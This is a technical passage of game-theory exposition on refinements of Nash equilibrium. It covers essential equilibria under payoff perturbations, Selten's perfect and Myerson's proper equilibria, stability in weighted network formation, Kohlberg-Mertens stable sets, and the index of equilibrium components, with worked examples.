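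The pair in the public-good game has no essential equilibrium either, although its equilibria are all strict. Let the two players have slightly different substitution rates, δ₁ = 1 − h₁ and δ₂ = 1 − h₂, with h₁ and h₂ small and positive. The equilibrium conditions x₁ = 1 − δ₁x₂ and x₂ = 1 − δ₂x₁ have the single solution

x₁ = h₁/(h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂), x₂ = h₂/(h₁ + h₂ − h₁h₂).

Both players are active in every equilibrium, because the neighbour's effort is at most 1 and replaces less than 1 unit of a player's own effort. As h₁ and h₂ go to zero, the efforts converge to (1/2, 1/2) if h₁ = h₂ and to (3/4, 1/4) if h₁ = 3h₂, so no equilibrium survives both sequences.

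The converse of essentiality requires every equilibrium of a nearby game to lie close to an equilibrium of the original. Balcan and Braverman (2018) study this condition in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* because an analyst who has only estimated the payoffs wants the computed equilibria to be close to true ones. A game with constant payoffs meets this condition because every profile is an equilibrium, but none of its equilibria is essential.

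### Infinite games and discontinuous payoffs

The covering argument extends to infinite games if the class of games has certain properties. The standard method, described by Carbonell-Nicolau (2015) in *Further results on essential Nash equilibria in normal-form games*, uses a class of games with compact action sets in which every game has an equilibrium and limits of equilibria are equilibria. The class must also be complete, so that a sequence of games whose mutual distances shrink to zero has a limit within the class. A theorem of Fort then shows that all equilibria are essential in most games of the class, and completeness ensures that these games form a dense set.

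Yu (1999), in *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games*, did this for games with convex, compact action sets. Each player's payoff must be concave in the player's own action and lower semicontinuous in the others' actions, meaning that when the others' actions converge, the payoff at the limit is never higher than the limit of the payoffs. The sum of all payoffs must be upper semicontinuous, meaning that when actions converge, the sum at the limit is never lower than the limit of the sums. Jumps that transfer payoff from one player to another can satisfy the condition on the sum.

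Yu's condition that payoffs be lower semicontinuous in the other players' actions fails in price competition between firms with equal costs. At equal prices above cost, each firm has half the market, but it loses all its customers if its rival's price falls slightly. Carbonell-Nicolau's 2010 paper replaced this condition with generalised payoff security. Roughly, a player must be able to secure almost the current payoff when the others change their actions slightly. A firm at a profitable tie can do this by cutting its own price a little. The paper also weakened concavity to quasiconcavity, which requires only that, for any payoff level, the actions giving a player at least that payoff form a convex set. A stronger, uniform version of payoff security gives the same result for mixed equilibria, without quasiconcavity.

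Scalzo (2013), in *Essential equilibria of discontinuous games*, extended the result to further games with discontinuous payoffs. For games with a potential, Scalzo's condition can be stated in terms of the potential alone and is weaker than upper semicontinuity. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium in potential games*, likewise proved that most games with a potential have an essential equilibrium in pure strategies.

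The standard proof does not apply to the class of games that satisfy better-reply security, Reny's condition for the existence of equilibria, because that class is not complete. In Carbonell-Nicolau's example, two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 receives 0 at (0, 0) and 1 everywhere else, and player 2 receives 1 at (0, 0) and 0 everywhere else. The profile (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, since player 1 would deviate. But at profiles near it, player 1 gets 1, the highest possible payoff, and player 2 has no reply that reliably earns more than 0. The game therefore fails better-reply security. Suppose we add x₁/n to player 1's payoff, where x₁ is the number player 1 picks. Player 1 can then secure 1 + 1/n by picking 1, and the game satisfies the condition for every n. As n grows, these games converge to the original game, which is outside the class.

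Carbonell-Nicolau's 2015 paper deals with this by imposing a stronger security condition and then adding all limits of the games that satisfy it. The enlarged class includes all continuous quasiconcave games with convex, compact action sets. It also includes some games without an equilibrium, such as the one in which a player who chooses x receives x if x is below 1 and 0 if x = 1. Still, games with equilibria are dense in the class.

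### Choosing the admissible perturbations

When action sets can change as well as payoffs, it is less obvious which games are close. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl (2018), in *Essential equilibrium in normal-form games with perturbed actions and payoffs*, consider a single player who picks x from 0 to 1 and receives 1 if x = 1 and 0 otherwise. Yu's measure of distance compares action sets and payoff functions separately. Under that measure, the game without the actions above 1 − 1/n converges to the original as n grows, although it lacks the only action that pays 1. All its remaining actions pay 0, so 1/2 is an equilibrium of the truncated game for every n ≥ 2, but not of the original. Carbonell-Nicolau and Wohl instead match each action in one game with an action in the other and compare the payoffs of matched actions. The truncated game is then close to the original only if its highest action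 pays nearly 1.

Even when action sets are fixed, the analyst must decide which payoff changes to admit. An obvious objection to the penalty −ε‖xᵢ − xᵢ*‖² is that the analyst must already know x* to write it down, and the perturbation in effect rewards players for doing what the analyst predicted. One could therefore require the analyst to fix the perturbation before looking at the equilibria.

That rule alone does not settle the prediction for the pair. The substitution rates 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₂ are defined without reference to any equilibrium, yet the ratio of h₁ to h₂ determines which division of effort survives. If both players must have the same rate δ, then (1/2, 1/2) survives every sequence in which δ tends to 1, from below or above, because equal efforts of 1/(1 + δ) are always an equilibrium. The extremes (1, 0) and (0, 1) survive only when δ approaches 1 from above. So (1/2, 1/2)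 is essential relative to games with a common δ, but not relative to games where the players' rates may differ.

Choosing the common-δ class therefore requires a strong reason to think that the two players are alike. When both rates are below 1, the limit is (1/2, 1/2) only if the ratio of their distances from 1 approaches 1, so it is not enough for both rates to be close to 1. Two farmers with identical fields might meet this requirement, but the prediction changes if one learns slightly less from the other's trials than the other learns in return.

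Several refinements differ mainly in the perturbations they admit. Hillas (1990), in *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, notes that Kohlberg and Mertens gave several definitions of a stable set of equilibria. Each described a minimal closed set such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium near it, and the definitions differed only in what counted as a small perturbation.

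Requiring survival along a single sequence can also be restrictive when the class of perturbations is narrow. Selten's perfect equilibrium requires only one sequence, but in every game in that sequence, players must choose each action with some small probability by mistake. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) adapts this idea to games whose outcomes are networks with weighted links. If payoffs are continuous and satisfy a form of quasiconcavity, at least one network survives. In some of these games, the requirement rules out networks that satisfy the paper's weaker condition, coalitionwise stability.

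## Small mistakes as a special kind of payoff change

Surviving a single perturbing sequence is a real test of an equilibrium only if the analyst restricts how payoffs may change, for example to the changes that small mistakes by the players would cause. This restriction underlies perfect equilibrium, which Selten (1975) developed for games with several stages in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. Selten's earlier proposal, subgame perfection, was meant to stop an equilibrium from prescribing irrational behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches, but he found that it did not remove all the difficulties with those parts. If every player makes every possible mistake with some small probability, play can reach every part of the game.

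### Minimum probabilities

Suppose that in a finite simultaneous-move game, each player i must play each action a with at least some minimum probability ηᵢ(a) > 0, where each player's minimums add up to less than 1. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of these constrained games as all the minimums go to zero along some sequence. Each constrained game has an equilibrium and the set of mixed strategies is compact, so every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium.

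The constrained games seem to differ from the original in the strategies they allow, with payoffs unchanged. But we can move the change into the payoffs. Let |ηᵢ| be the sum of player i's minimums. A strategy σᵢ respects the minimums exactly when

σᵢ = (1 − |ηᵢ|)τᵢ + ηᵢ

for some mixed strategy τᵢ, which can be any mixed strategy at all. We can read τᵢ as what player i intends. With probability |ηᵢ| the player's hand slips and picks an action in proportion to the minimums, and otherwise the player carries out τᵢ. Now let the players choose their intentions freely, and give them the payoffs

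vᵢ(τ) = uᵢ((1 − |η|)τ + η),

where the expression in brackets applies to each player separately. A profile σ is an equilibrium of the constrained game exactly when the corresponding τ is an equilibrium of this unconstrained one.

The new game is an ordinary finite game with its own payoff table. The probability that anyone slips is at most the sum of the |ηᵢ|, so no entry for player i changes by more than that sum times the gap between i's highest and lowest payoffs. As the minimums vanish, the tables converge to the original one, and τ and σ have the same limits. Vanishing mistakes therefore produce a particular kind of perturbing sequence. *On essential, (strictly) perfect equilibria* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2014) rewrites mistakes as payoff changes in the same way for games with infinitely many actions, where player i slips with probability δᵢ and then draws an action from a fixed distribution.

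### Why mistakes remove what a bonus keeps

To tell the players apart in Nash's example, we now call player 1's actions T and B and player 2's L and R. The profile (T, L) gives each player a payoff of 1, and every other profile gives each player 0. If every action has the minimum probability ε, each player's payoffs in the rewritten game are as follows.

| Intended actions | L | R |
|---|---|---|
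| T | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| B | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |

At ε = 0.01 the entries are 0.9801 and 0.0099 in the top row, and 0.0099 and 0.0001 in the bottom row. T is better than B in both columns, and by symmetry L is better than R in both rows, so (T, L) is the only equilibrium. The same is true when the minimum probabilities are unequal. Player 1's gain from intending T instead of B is 1 − η₁(T) − η₁(B), times the probability that player 2 actually plays L, and both factors are positive whatever player 2 intends. So (B, R) is not the limit of equilibria for any sequence of mistake probabilities that goes to zero.

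A small bonus for both players at (B, R) has the opposite effect and, as before, lets (B, R) survive.

No choice of minimum probabilities can reproduce that bonus, because mistakes only reweight the original payoffs. In any finite game with mistakes, a player's gain from intending one action instead of another is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the gains in the original game. The average covers everything the other players might do, with positive weight on every case. If a weakly dominates b, the gains from choosing a over b are never negative and at least one is positive, so their average is positive. The bonus makes B better than T against R, which it is not in the original table.

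Considering only the payoff changes that come from small mistakes rules out more equilibria than allowing all small payoff changes. If all changes are allowed, some bonus will always preserve a given equilibrium. Mistakes never give a weakly dominated action such a bonus, so perfect equilibria never use one. The underlying principle, as Hillas and Kohlberg put it in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, is that strategies nobody expects still matter "when it comes to breaking ties". Van Damme reports that with two players, every equilibrium in undominated strategies is also perfect. With three or more players this can fail, because an undominated strategy may be a best reply only if the other players' mistakes are correlated, and Selten assumes that players make mistakes independently.

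The sharper answer depends on having a good reason to restrict the class of payoff changes. An analyst who is unsure of the payoffs themselves has no obvious reason to exclude the bonus. Van Damme's survey *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991) describes a result of Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine in which players have slight private information about payoffs, possibly including each other's. Every equilibrium in pure strategies is then a limit of strict equilibria of slightly perturbed games. Van Damme concludes that when a model is incomplete, one cannot tell which equilibria are credible without knowing what the model leaves out. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (Graber, 2025), which applies a similar idea of vanishing noise to games with a continuum of players, also treats each selection principle as a modelling choice.

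Which outcomes are perfect can depend on where mistakes occur. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 first chooses between L and R. After L, player 2 chooses between payoffs of (1, 2) and (0, 0). After R, player 1 moves again and chooses between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose that players slip independently at each move, with probability ε₁ at player 1's second move and ε₂ at player 2's move. Choosing L then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1 − ε₂, and choosing R gives 1 − ε₁. If player 1 considers their own slips more likely than player 2's, they will choose L, so the outcome (1, 2) is perfect. But if we write the game as a table of complete plans and apply the minimum probabilities to whole plans, only (1, 1) is perfect, because L is weakly dominated. The plan "R, then take (1, 1)" guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, while L gives 1 or 0.

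### Costly mistakes and all mistakes

Perfect equilibrium does not restrict the relative sizes of the mistakes, and this can bring back equilibria that the refinement was meant to remove. We add a third action, c, to Nash's example and give each player the following payoffs.

| Own action | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −3 | −3 | −3 |

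Strategy c is strictly worse than both alternatives, yet its presence makes (b, b) perfect. If the other player intends b but plays a or c by mistake, each with probability ε, then a earns ε − 2ε = −ε and b earns 0, so b is the best reply.

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed proper equilibrium to deal with this weakness. A profile is ε-proper if it gives every action positive probability and if, whenever one action earns less than another against it, the worse action has at most ε times the probability of the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε → 0. The definition assumes that players try harder to avoid mistakes that lose them more. In the example, c always earns less than a, so if the other player plays a with probability α, they play c with probability at most εα. Playing a then earns at least α(1 − 2ε), which is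 positive for ε below 1/2, while b earns 0. Since b is worse than a, it must also be rare, so only (a, a) is proper.

Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Proper equilibrium also partly resolves the conflict between tables and stages. Van Damme reports that a proper equilibrium of a table leads to the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium in every staged game with that table. In a sequential equilibrium, players act optimally at every point where they might have to move, given consistent beliefs about how play got there. Still, it is a strong assumption that mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer by an order of magnitude, and players may make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how much they lose.

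Okada's strictly perfect equilibrium must survive every sequence of vanishing mistakes, whatever their relative sizes. Such an equilibrium may not exist, as in a game that van Damme uses for a different purpose. Player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2, which leaves player 2 with 0, or choose l or r. Player 2 chooses l or r at the same time. If player 1 chooses l or r, player 1 gets 1 when the choices match and player 2 gets 1 when they differ, and the other player gets 0 in each case.

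Player 1 takes the safe payoff in every equilibrium, and player 2 may then do anything. When mistakes are possible, player 1 chooses l and r only with their minimum probabilities. Player 2's only best reply is l if a mistaken choice of r is more likely, and r if a mistaken choice of l is more likely. No strategy of player 2 is a best reply in both cases, so the game has no strictly perfect equilibrium. It has exactly one proper equilibrium, in which player 2 chooses l and r with equal probability. If player 2 favoured l, player 1 would lose more by choosing r than l and so would choose r less often, which would make player 2 prefer r.

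In finite games, every essential equilibrium is strictly perfect, since an equilibrium that survives all small payoff changes also survives those caused by small mistakes. The converse is false. A single player who gets 0 from both actions, a and b, still gets 0 after any mistake, so mistakes never break the tie. Both actions are therefore strictly perfect, but neither is essential, because other small payoff changes can break the tie.

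In infinite games, being essential does not by itself guarantee that an equilibrium survives small mistakes, because it is essential relative to a class of games and mistakes may lead outside that class. In an example by Carbonell-Nicolau, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 receives a payoff of 1 for choosing 1, or if both players choose 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Player 2 always receives 0. For one pattern of slips, the game with those slips built into its payoffs falls outside the class that contains the original, however unlikely the slips are. Carbonell-Nicolau also identified narrower classes in which all equilibria of most games are both essential and strictly perfect. A strictly perfect equilibrium is, in Kohlberg and Mertens's terms, a stable set with a single member.

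### Infinitely many actions

Selten's definition does not carry over directly to infinite action sets. A player who chooses a number from 0 to 1 cannot give every number positive probability, because at most countably many can have it. One common solution is to require only that every open interval have positive probability. Another is to approximate the game with finite games, but some equilibria that give every open set positive probability are not limits of equilibria of any such finite games.

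*A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer description of what a strategy might do by mistake, called its carrier. A strategy's carrier is the collection of all sets of actions to which the strategy gives positive probability. For example, suppose one strategy draws uniformly from 0 to 1, and another makes the same draw half the time and otherwise picks exactly 1. Both give positive probability to every interval, but only the second gives positive probability to the set {1}, so their carriers differ.

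A Nash equilibrium is then perfect if, for every possible carrier, there are profiles arbitrarily close to the equilibrium whose carriers include the given one and which have a best response that is also close to the equilibrium. The formal definition uses nets, which generalise sequences. A sequence would not be enough even when players choose numbers from 0 to 1, because all its strategies together can give positive probability to only countably many numbers, so some possible mistake would always be missing.

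For finite games, the definition agrees with Selten's. Flesch and colleagues prove that a perfect equilibrium exists whenever action sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are continuous. They also prove existence for arbitrary action sets if payoffs are uniform limits of functions that take finitely many values and probabilities need only be finitely additive. Equilibria in weakly dominant strategies are always perfect.

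The definition does not always exclude weakly dominated strategies, and no definition that guarantees existence could. In an example of van Damme's, two players each choose a number from 0 to 1/2. Player i receives xᵢ if xᵢ is at most half of xⱼ, and xⱼ(1 − xᵢ)/(2 − xⱼ) otherwise. The best reply is always half the other's number, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0). But 0 is weakly dominated, because any positive number gives a higher payoff when the other player's number is positive and the same payoff when it is 0. Flesch and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, perfect equilibrium strategies are limits of undominated ones. In the example, every positive number up to 1/4 is undominated, because it is the unique best reply to its double, and 0 is a limit of these numbers.

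### Mistakes in the strength of links

In models of network formation the players choose the links, unlike in the public-good game, where the network is fixed. Suppose each link has a strength from 0 to 1. Either player can weaken a link alone, but strengthening it requires both. A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by weakening one of their links and no two players would both gain by strengthening the link between them. Jackson and Wolinsky introduced this condition for links that are either present or absent, and Bich and Morhaim extended it to links of varying strength.

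*On perfect pairwise stable networks* (Bich and Teteryatnikova, 2023) adapts Selten's idea to this setting. In the mistake version, a network x is perfect pairwise stable if there is a sequence of networks converging to x, with all link strengths strictly between 0 and 1, such that each link's strength in x remains stable when all the other links take their strengths from any network in the sequence. The perturbed-game version requires every link's strength to lie between ε and 1 − ε, and selects the limits, as ε goes to 0, of networks that are pairwise stable under this restriction.

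We can again turn the restriction on strengths into a change in payoffs. If we write each strength as ε + (1 − 2ε)z, where z runs from 0 to 1, we can treat the players as choosing z. If the original payoffs are continuous, the payoffs as functions of z converge to the original ones as ε → 0.

*Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* extends the model to groups of any size and to people with limited time or money. Each group e has a weight between 0 and a capacity cₑ, and the weights of person i's groups cannot sum to more than a budget bᵢ. A network is coalitionwise stable if no member of a group gains by lowering the group's weight and no increase within the members' budgets benefits them all. In the perturbed game, each weight must stay between εₑ and cₑ − εₑ, and each person must leave at least ηᵢ of their budget unused. A perturbed equilibrium is a limit of stable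 networks of these games as every εₑ and ηᵢ goes to zero. One exists if payoffs are continuous and each person's payoff is quasiconcave in the weight of each group they belong to. Because budgets link the weights, rescaling each weight separately may no longer turn the perturbed game into the original game with different payoffs.

One of the paper's examples has three people, each with a budget of 1. Link e joins persons 1 and 2, and link f joins persons 1 and 3. Person 1 always receives 0, person 2 receives −xₑx_f, and person 3 receives x_f, where xₑ and x_f are the strengths of the links. Since person 1 never gains, strengthening a link never benefits everyone. Person 2 gains by weakening e whenever both links have positive strength. So a network is stable exactly when at least one of the two links has strength 0.

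In the perturbed game f always has positive strength, so person 2 reduces e to its minimum. As the margins vanish, xₑ goes to 0, so the networks that survive are those with xₑ = 0 and any x_f from 0 to 1. The perturbation removes the networks with xₑ > 0 and x_f = 0, in which person 2 accepts e only because f is completely absent. It does not rule out any value of x_f when xₑ = 0, because person 1 is indifferent to f at every strength of e, including those produced by mistakes.

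In a similar example about joint research, researcher 1 loses from a project with researcher 3 and is indifferent to a project with researcher 2 as long as the project with researcher 3 is inactive. If the project with researcher 3 has any positive intensity, researcher 1 prefers to end the one with researcher 2. Without perturbations, the project with researcher 2 can have any intensity as long as the other is inactive. Perturbations rule out all of these networks except the one with neither project. The paper interprets the discarded networks as inherited collaborations that researcher 1 has no strict reason to end.

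### When the two versions agree

In finite games, the mistake version and the perturbed-game version of perfection are equivalent. Selten proved that an equilibrium σ is perfect exactly when it is a best reply to every profile in some sequence that converges to σ and gives every action positive probability. One direction is easy. In an equilibrium of a constrained game, any action played with more than its minimum probability must be a best reply. As the minimums shrink to zero and the equilibria converge to σ, every action with positive probability in σ is eventually played with more than its minimum, and from then on it is a best reply to those equilibria.

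This argument fails when network payoffs are curved in a link's strength. In another research example, without budgets, researchers 1 and 2 each receive xₑ − xₑ² − ½xₑx_f from their joint project e and the competing project f. Researcher 3 receives −½x_f and so always wants less of f. In the perturbed game, f is at its minimum ε and the best intensity for e is 1/2 − ε/4. These networks converge to (1/2, 0) as ε goes to 0, so (1/2, 0) is a perturbed equilibrium. But in any nearby network with x_f > 0, researchers 1 and 2 would prefer an intensity for e slightly below 1/2. The mistake version therefore rejects (1/2, 0), and because no other network is stable, no equilibrium remains.

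The mistake version holds the limiting strength fixed while the other links vary, whereas the perturbed game lets it adjust. Requiring the equilibrium strategy itself to be a best response to nearby profiles seems too strict when the best response moves smoothly, because a prediction of 1/2 is hardly fragile if a small disturbance shifts it to 0.499. Flesch and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their definition by requiring only a best response close to the equilibrium.

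Bich and Teteryatnikova showed that the two versions agree if each person's payoff is strictly monotone in the strength of each of their links, given the strengths of the other links. Each person then wants each of their links to be either as strong or as weak as possible, so the best strength is never an interior value, such as 1/2, that a small change elsewhere could gradually shift.

With budgets, the mistake version first needs a workable definition. Suppose person 1 has a budget of 1 and the only stable network is xₑ = 1, x_f = 0. In any nearby network with x_f > 0, raising the strength of e to 1 while keeping x_f fixed would exceed the budget. Requiring the limiting strength to fit within the budget alongside the nearby network's other link would rule out the only candidate. Dropping this requirement is not enough if everyone wants both links to be as strong as possible. The limiting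 strengths would then have to use up whatever the nearby network leaves free. If xₑⁿ and x_fⁿ are the strengths in the nearby network, xₑ would have to be at least 1 − x_fⁿ and x_f at least 1 − xₑⁿ. Because the nearby network leaves some budget unused, xₑ and x_f would add up to more than the budget of 1.

*Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* therefore uses the limiting network to set the constraints on deviations and the nearby networks to evaluate payoffs. With this definition, the two versions again select the same networks if payoffs are continuous and strictly monotone in each group's weight for every member. For existence, payoffs may be flat in places, as long as each member's payoff never falls, or never rises, as the group's weight increases, and this direction doesn't depend on the other weights.

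## Sets of equilibria that survive every payoff change

A finite game always has an equilibrium that survives some sequence of small mistakes, but may have none that survives every small payoff change. One response is to look for a set of equilibria instead of a single one. A closed set S of equilibria is essential relative to a class of games if for every r > 0 there is an η > 0 such that every game in the class within distance η of the original has an equilibrium within r of some member of S. Different perturbed games may have equilibria near different members. An equilibrium is essential if the set containing only that equilibrium is essential.

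The two-player public-good game shows the difference. As the players' substitution rates, 1 − h₁ and 1 − h₂, rise to 1, the ratio of h₁ to h₂ determines which division of effort survives. A ratio of α to 1 − α selects (α, 1 − α). The limit is (0, 1) if h₁ shrinks much faster than h₂, and (1, 0) if h₂ shrinks much faster than h₁. Each point on the segment is therefore the only one to survive some sequence of perturbations, so no single point is essential, and neither is any closed set that leaves out part of the segment.

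The whole segment is essential, as long as the perturbed games have equilibria. If these equilibria stayed away from the segment as the perturbations shrank, some subsequence would converge to a profile outside it. That profile would be an equilibrium of the original game by the closed-graph property, which is impossible because all equilibria of the original game lie on the segment.

By the same argument, the set of all equilibria is essential in any game with compact action sets and continuous payoffs, as long as the nearby games have equilibria. To rule out any equilibria, we therefore have to look for smaller essential sets, such as minimal ones or single components.

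### The three definitions of Kohlberg and Mertens

In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) began with properties a solution should have. Every game should have a solution, and each solution should be a connected set of equilibria in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. Each solution should also contain a backward induction equilibrium, meaning one that is rational at every stage of the game. If we delete a dominated strategy, each solution of the original game should contain a solution of the smaller game. Solutions should also be invariant, meaning that adding a redundant strategy doesn't change them.

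They then defined three kinds of set, one for each kind of perturbation below. Each is a minimal closed set such that every game perturbed slightly in that way has an equilibrium near the set.

| Set | What the analyst perturbs | Can it contain weakly dominated strategies? | Does it always contain a backward-induction equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstable | all payoffs, in the game and in every equivalent game | yes | yes |
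| Fully stable | strategy sets: each player must choose from a polyhedron just inside the original set | yes | yes |
| Stable | intended strategies: σᵢ becomes (1 − δᵢ)σᵢ + δᵢτᵢ, where δᵢ is small and τᵢ gives every action positive probability | no | no |

The last "no" applies to the earlier game in which player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2 or play a matching game. In the matching game, each player chooses l or r, and player 1 wants the choices to match while player 2 wants them to differ. Whatever player 1's mistakes, l or r is a best reply for player 2, so the two equilibria in which player 1 plays safe and player 2 plays l or r for certain form a stable set. But if player 1 chooses between l and r only after declining the safe payoff, rational play in the matching game requires player 2 to choose l and r with equal probability. The stable set does not contain that equilibrium and is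 not connected.

Full stability restores the missing equilibrium. Suppose player 1's restricted strategy set has two corners near the safe choice. Both give the safe choice the same probability, but l is more likely at one and r at the other. If player 2 favours l, player 1 moves to the corner with more l, and player 2 then prefers r. In the only equilibrium, player 2 mixes equally between l and r.

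### Redundant strategies and dominated strategies

Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road, and we add "toss a coin" to one driver's list of actions. That driver could already toss a coin, so the new action adds no possibilities. Two games are equivalent if deleting every action that duplicates a mixture of others makes them the same, apart from the names of strategies. Invariance requires equivalent games to have equivalent solutions.

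Redundant actions matter for payoff perturbations because the analyst can change the duplicate's payoff without changing the original's. The following small game shows the effect. Govindan and Wilson (2025) take it from Kohlberg and Mertens in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*. Player 1 chooses the row, and each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
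|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 always plays Top, which leaves player 2 indifferent between Left and Right, so Top with any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. A bonus of 1/n for player 2 at (Top, Right) makes that the only equilibrium, and the same bonus at (Top, Left) makes (Top, Left) the only one. If we may change only the payoffs in this table, (Top, Left) and (Top, Right) together form an essential set.

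We can give player 2 a third action, equivalent to playing Left with probability 0.3 and Right with probability 0.7. Adding a bonus to this action's payoff makes it player 2's only equilibrium choice. We can do the same for any other mixture, so the hyperstable set must contain the whole segment of equilibria.

The hyperstable set therefore contains Right, which Left weakly dominates. If player 1 might slip and play Bottom, Left is strictly better, so (Top, Left) alone is the stable set. Hyperstability cannot exclude Right because it allows player 2 to have a slight preference for Right that the model omits, and any such preference breaks the tie at Top.

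### The index as a signed count

Checking every small payoff change in every equivalent game is rarely practical. Computing a component's index, which is an integer, is often a much easier way to tell whether the component survives all of these changes.

Let f be a continuous map from profiles to profiles, with the equilibria as its fixed points. Suppose first that a profile is a number from 0 to 1 and that there are finitely many equilibria, all strictly between 0 and 1. Count +1 for each equilibrium where the graph of f crosses the diagonal from above to below, −1 for each where it crosses from below to above, and 0 for each where it touches the diagonal without crossing. The graph starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the total must be +1.

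With more dimensions, the index of an isolated equilibrium is the sign of the determinant of the derivative matrix of x − f(x), provided the determinant is not zero. For a continuum of equilibria, we perturb the map slightly so that only equilibria with non-zero determinants remain nearby, and add up their signs. This sum does not depend on the choice of small perturbation. The indices of all components of a game still sum to +1. A strict equilibrium of a finite game has index +1, so "both left" and "both right" in the drivers' game each have index +1. The mixed equilibrium must therefore have index −1 to bring the sum to +1.

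Let f be the best-response map for the pair of players with a common substitution rate δ, and let x be their action profile. When both players are active, the derivative matrix of x − f(x) has 1 on the diagonal and δ elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − δ². This is zero at δ = 1, so we have to perturb the payoffs in that case.

- For δ slightly below 1, the only equilibrium has equal efforts and index +1.
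- For δ slightly above 1, the equal-effort equilibrium has index −1. The profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also equilibria, each with index +1, because the strictly inactive player's best response stays at zero after any small change.

Both counts equal +1, the index of the segment. The equal-effort equilibrium contributes +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so the index is a property of the whole component, not of its individual points.

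*O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) proves that, once redundant strategies are added to a finite game, small payoff changes can produce equilibria equivalent to chosen profiles near a component. The profiles must be finite in number, lie close enough to the component, and give every action positive probability. Each is assigned a sign, and the signs must sum to the component's index. Some arbitrarily small payoff change then makes the equilibria near the component equivalent to exactly these profiles, with these signs. Survival of payoff changes can therefore distinguish one component from another, but once redundant strategies are allowed, it gives no reason to prefer one point of a component to another.

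### Why a non-zero index guarantees survival

Every component lies inside a small region whose boundary contains no equilibria. By the closed-graph property, a sufficiently small payoff change cannot put an equilibrium on that boundary. The signed count of equilibria inside the region therefore stays the same, because equilibria can enter or leave only through the boundary, and those that appear or vanish inside do so in groups whose signs cancel. A region without equilibria has a count of zero, so if the component's index is not zero, every sufficiently near game has an equilibrium in the region, and the component is essential. Since the indices of a finite game's components sum to +1, at least one component has a non-zero index.

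When the index is zero, the nearby equilibria may cancel completely. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, discusses a three-player game, due to E. Solan and O. N. Solan, in which each player chooses between a and b. Let the players choose a with probabilities ½ + u, ½ + v and ½ + w. Their gains from choosing a instead of b are then

4(v − w + vw), 4(w − u + uw) and 4(u − v + uv).

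All three gains are zero at u = v = w = 0, so equal mixing by everyone is an equilibrium. Its determinant is zero, so the sign rule does not apply, but we can find nearby equilibria by substitution. Setting the second gain to zero gives w = u/(1 + u), and setting the first to zero then gives v = u/(1 + 2u). Player 3's gain becomes 12u²/(1 + 2u), which is never negative near u = 0. If player 3 receives a small bonus for choosing a, the gain is positive everywhere near u = 0, so there is no equilibrium nearby. If the bonus is for choosing b, there are two equilibria nearby, one on each side of u = 0, with opposite signs. The index is therefore 0.

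Pahl proves that, for a class of equilibria that includes this one, an equilibrium survives all small payoff changes if and only if its index is not zero. The class consists of isolated equilibria that give every action positive probability and whose derivative matrix is only one short of full rank. Their index is always −1, 0 or +1. Without the rank condition, every integer is the index of some isolated equilibrium that gives every action positive probability in a three-player game.

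A component with index zero can survive every small payoff change in the original game, and Hauk and Hurkens (2002) found an example. They conjectured that such a component would fail to survive small payoff changes in some equivalent game, so the hyperstable components would be exactly those with a non-zero index.

Pahl and Pimienta (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, proved this equivalence for two-player games with several stages. Given a game tree in which players remember what they knew and did, the equivalence holds for all payoffs at the ends of the tree except a set of lower dimension. Here "hyperstable" describes a whole component that survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game. Govindan and Wilson report that a second paper by Pahl and Pimienta extends the theorem to any number of players, but conjecture that the equivalence fails for some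 finite games with special payoffs.

Pahl and Pimienta illustrate the theorem with an entry game. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter. After entry, player 1 chooses L or R and player 2 simultaneously chooses ℓ or r. The payoffs are (3, 1) at (L, ℓ), (1, 3) at (R, r) and (0, 0) otherwise. The equilibrium in which player 1 enters and they play (L, ℓ) is strict, so its index is +1. In all other equilibria, player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose r with probability at least 1/3. These equilibria form the only other component, so its index must be 0.

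A single payoff change in the table of complete plans confirms that staying out does not survive. Suppose player 2 gets a bonus of 1/n for planning ℓ when player 1 stays out. Player 1 would never plan to enter and choose R, which yields at most 1. Player 2 strictly prefers ℓ whether player 1 stays out or enters with L. But then player 1 gets 3 by entering with L, more than by staying out, so no equilibrium remains near the component.

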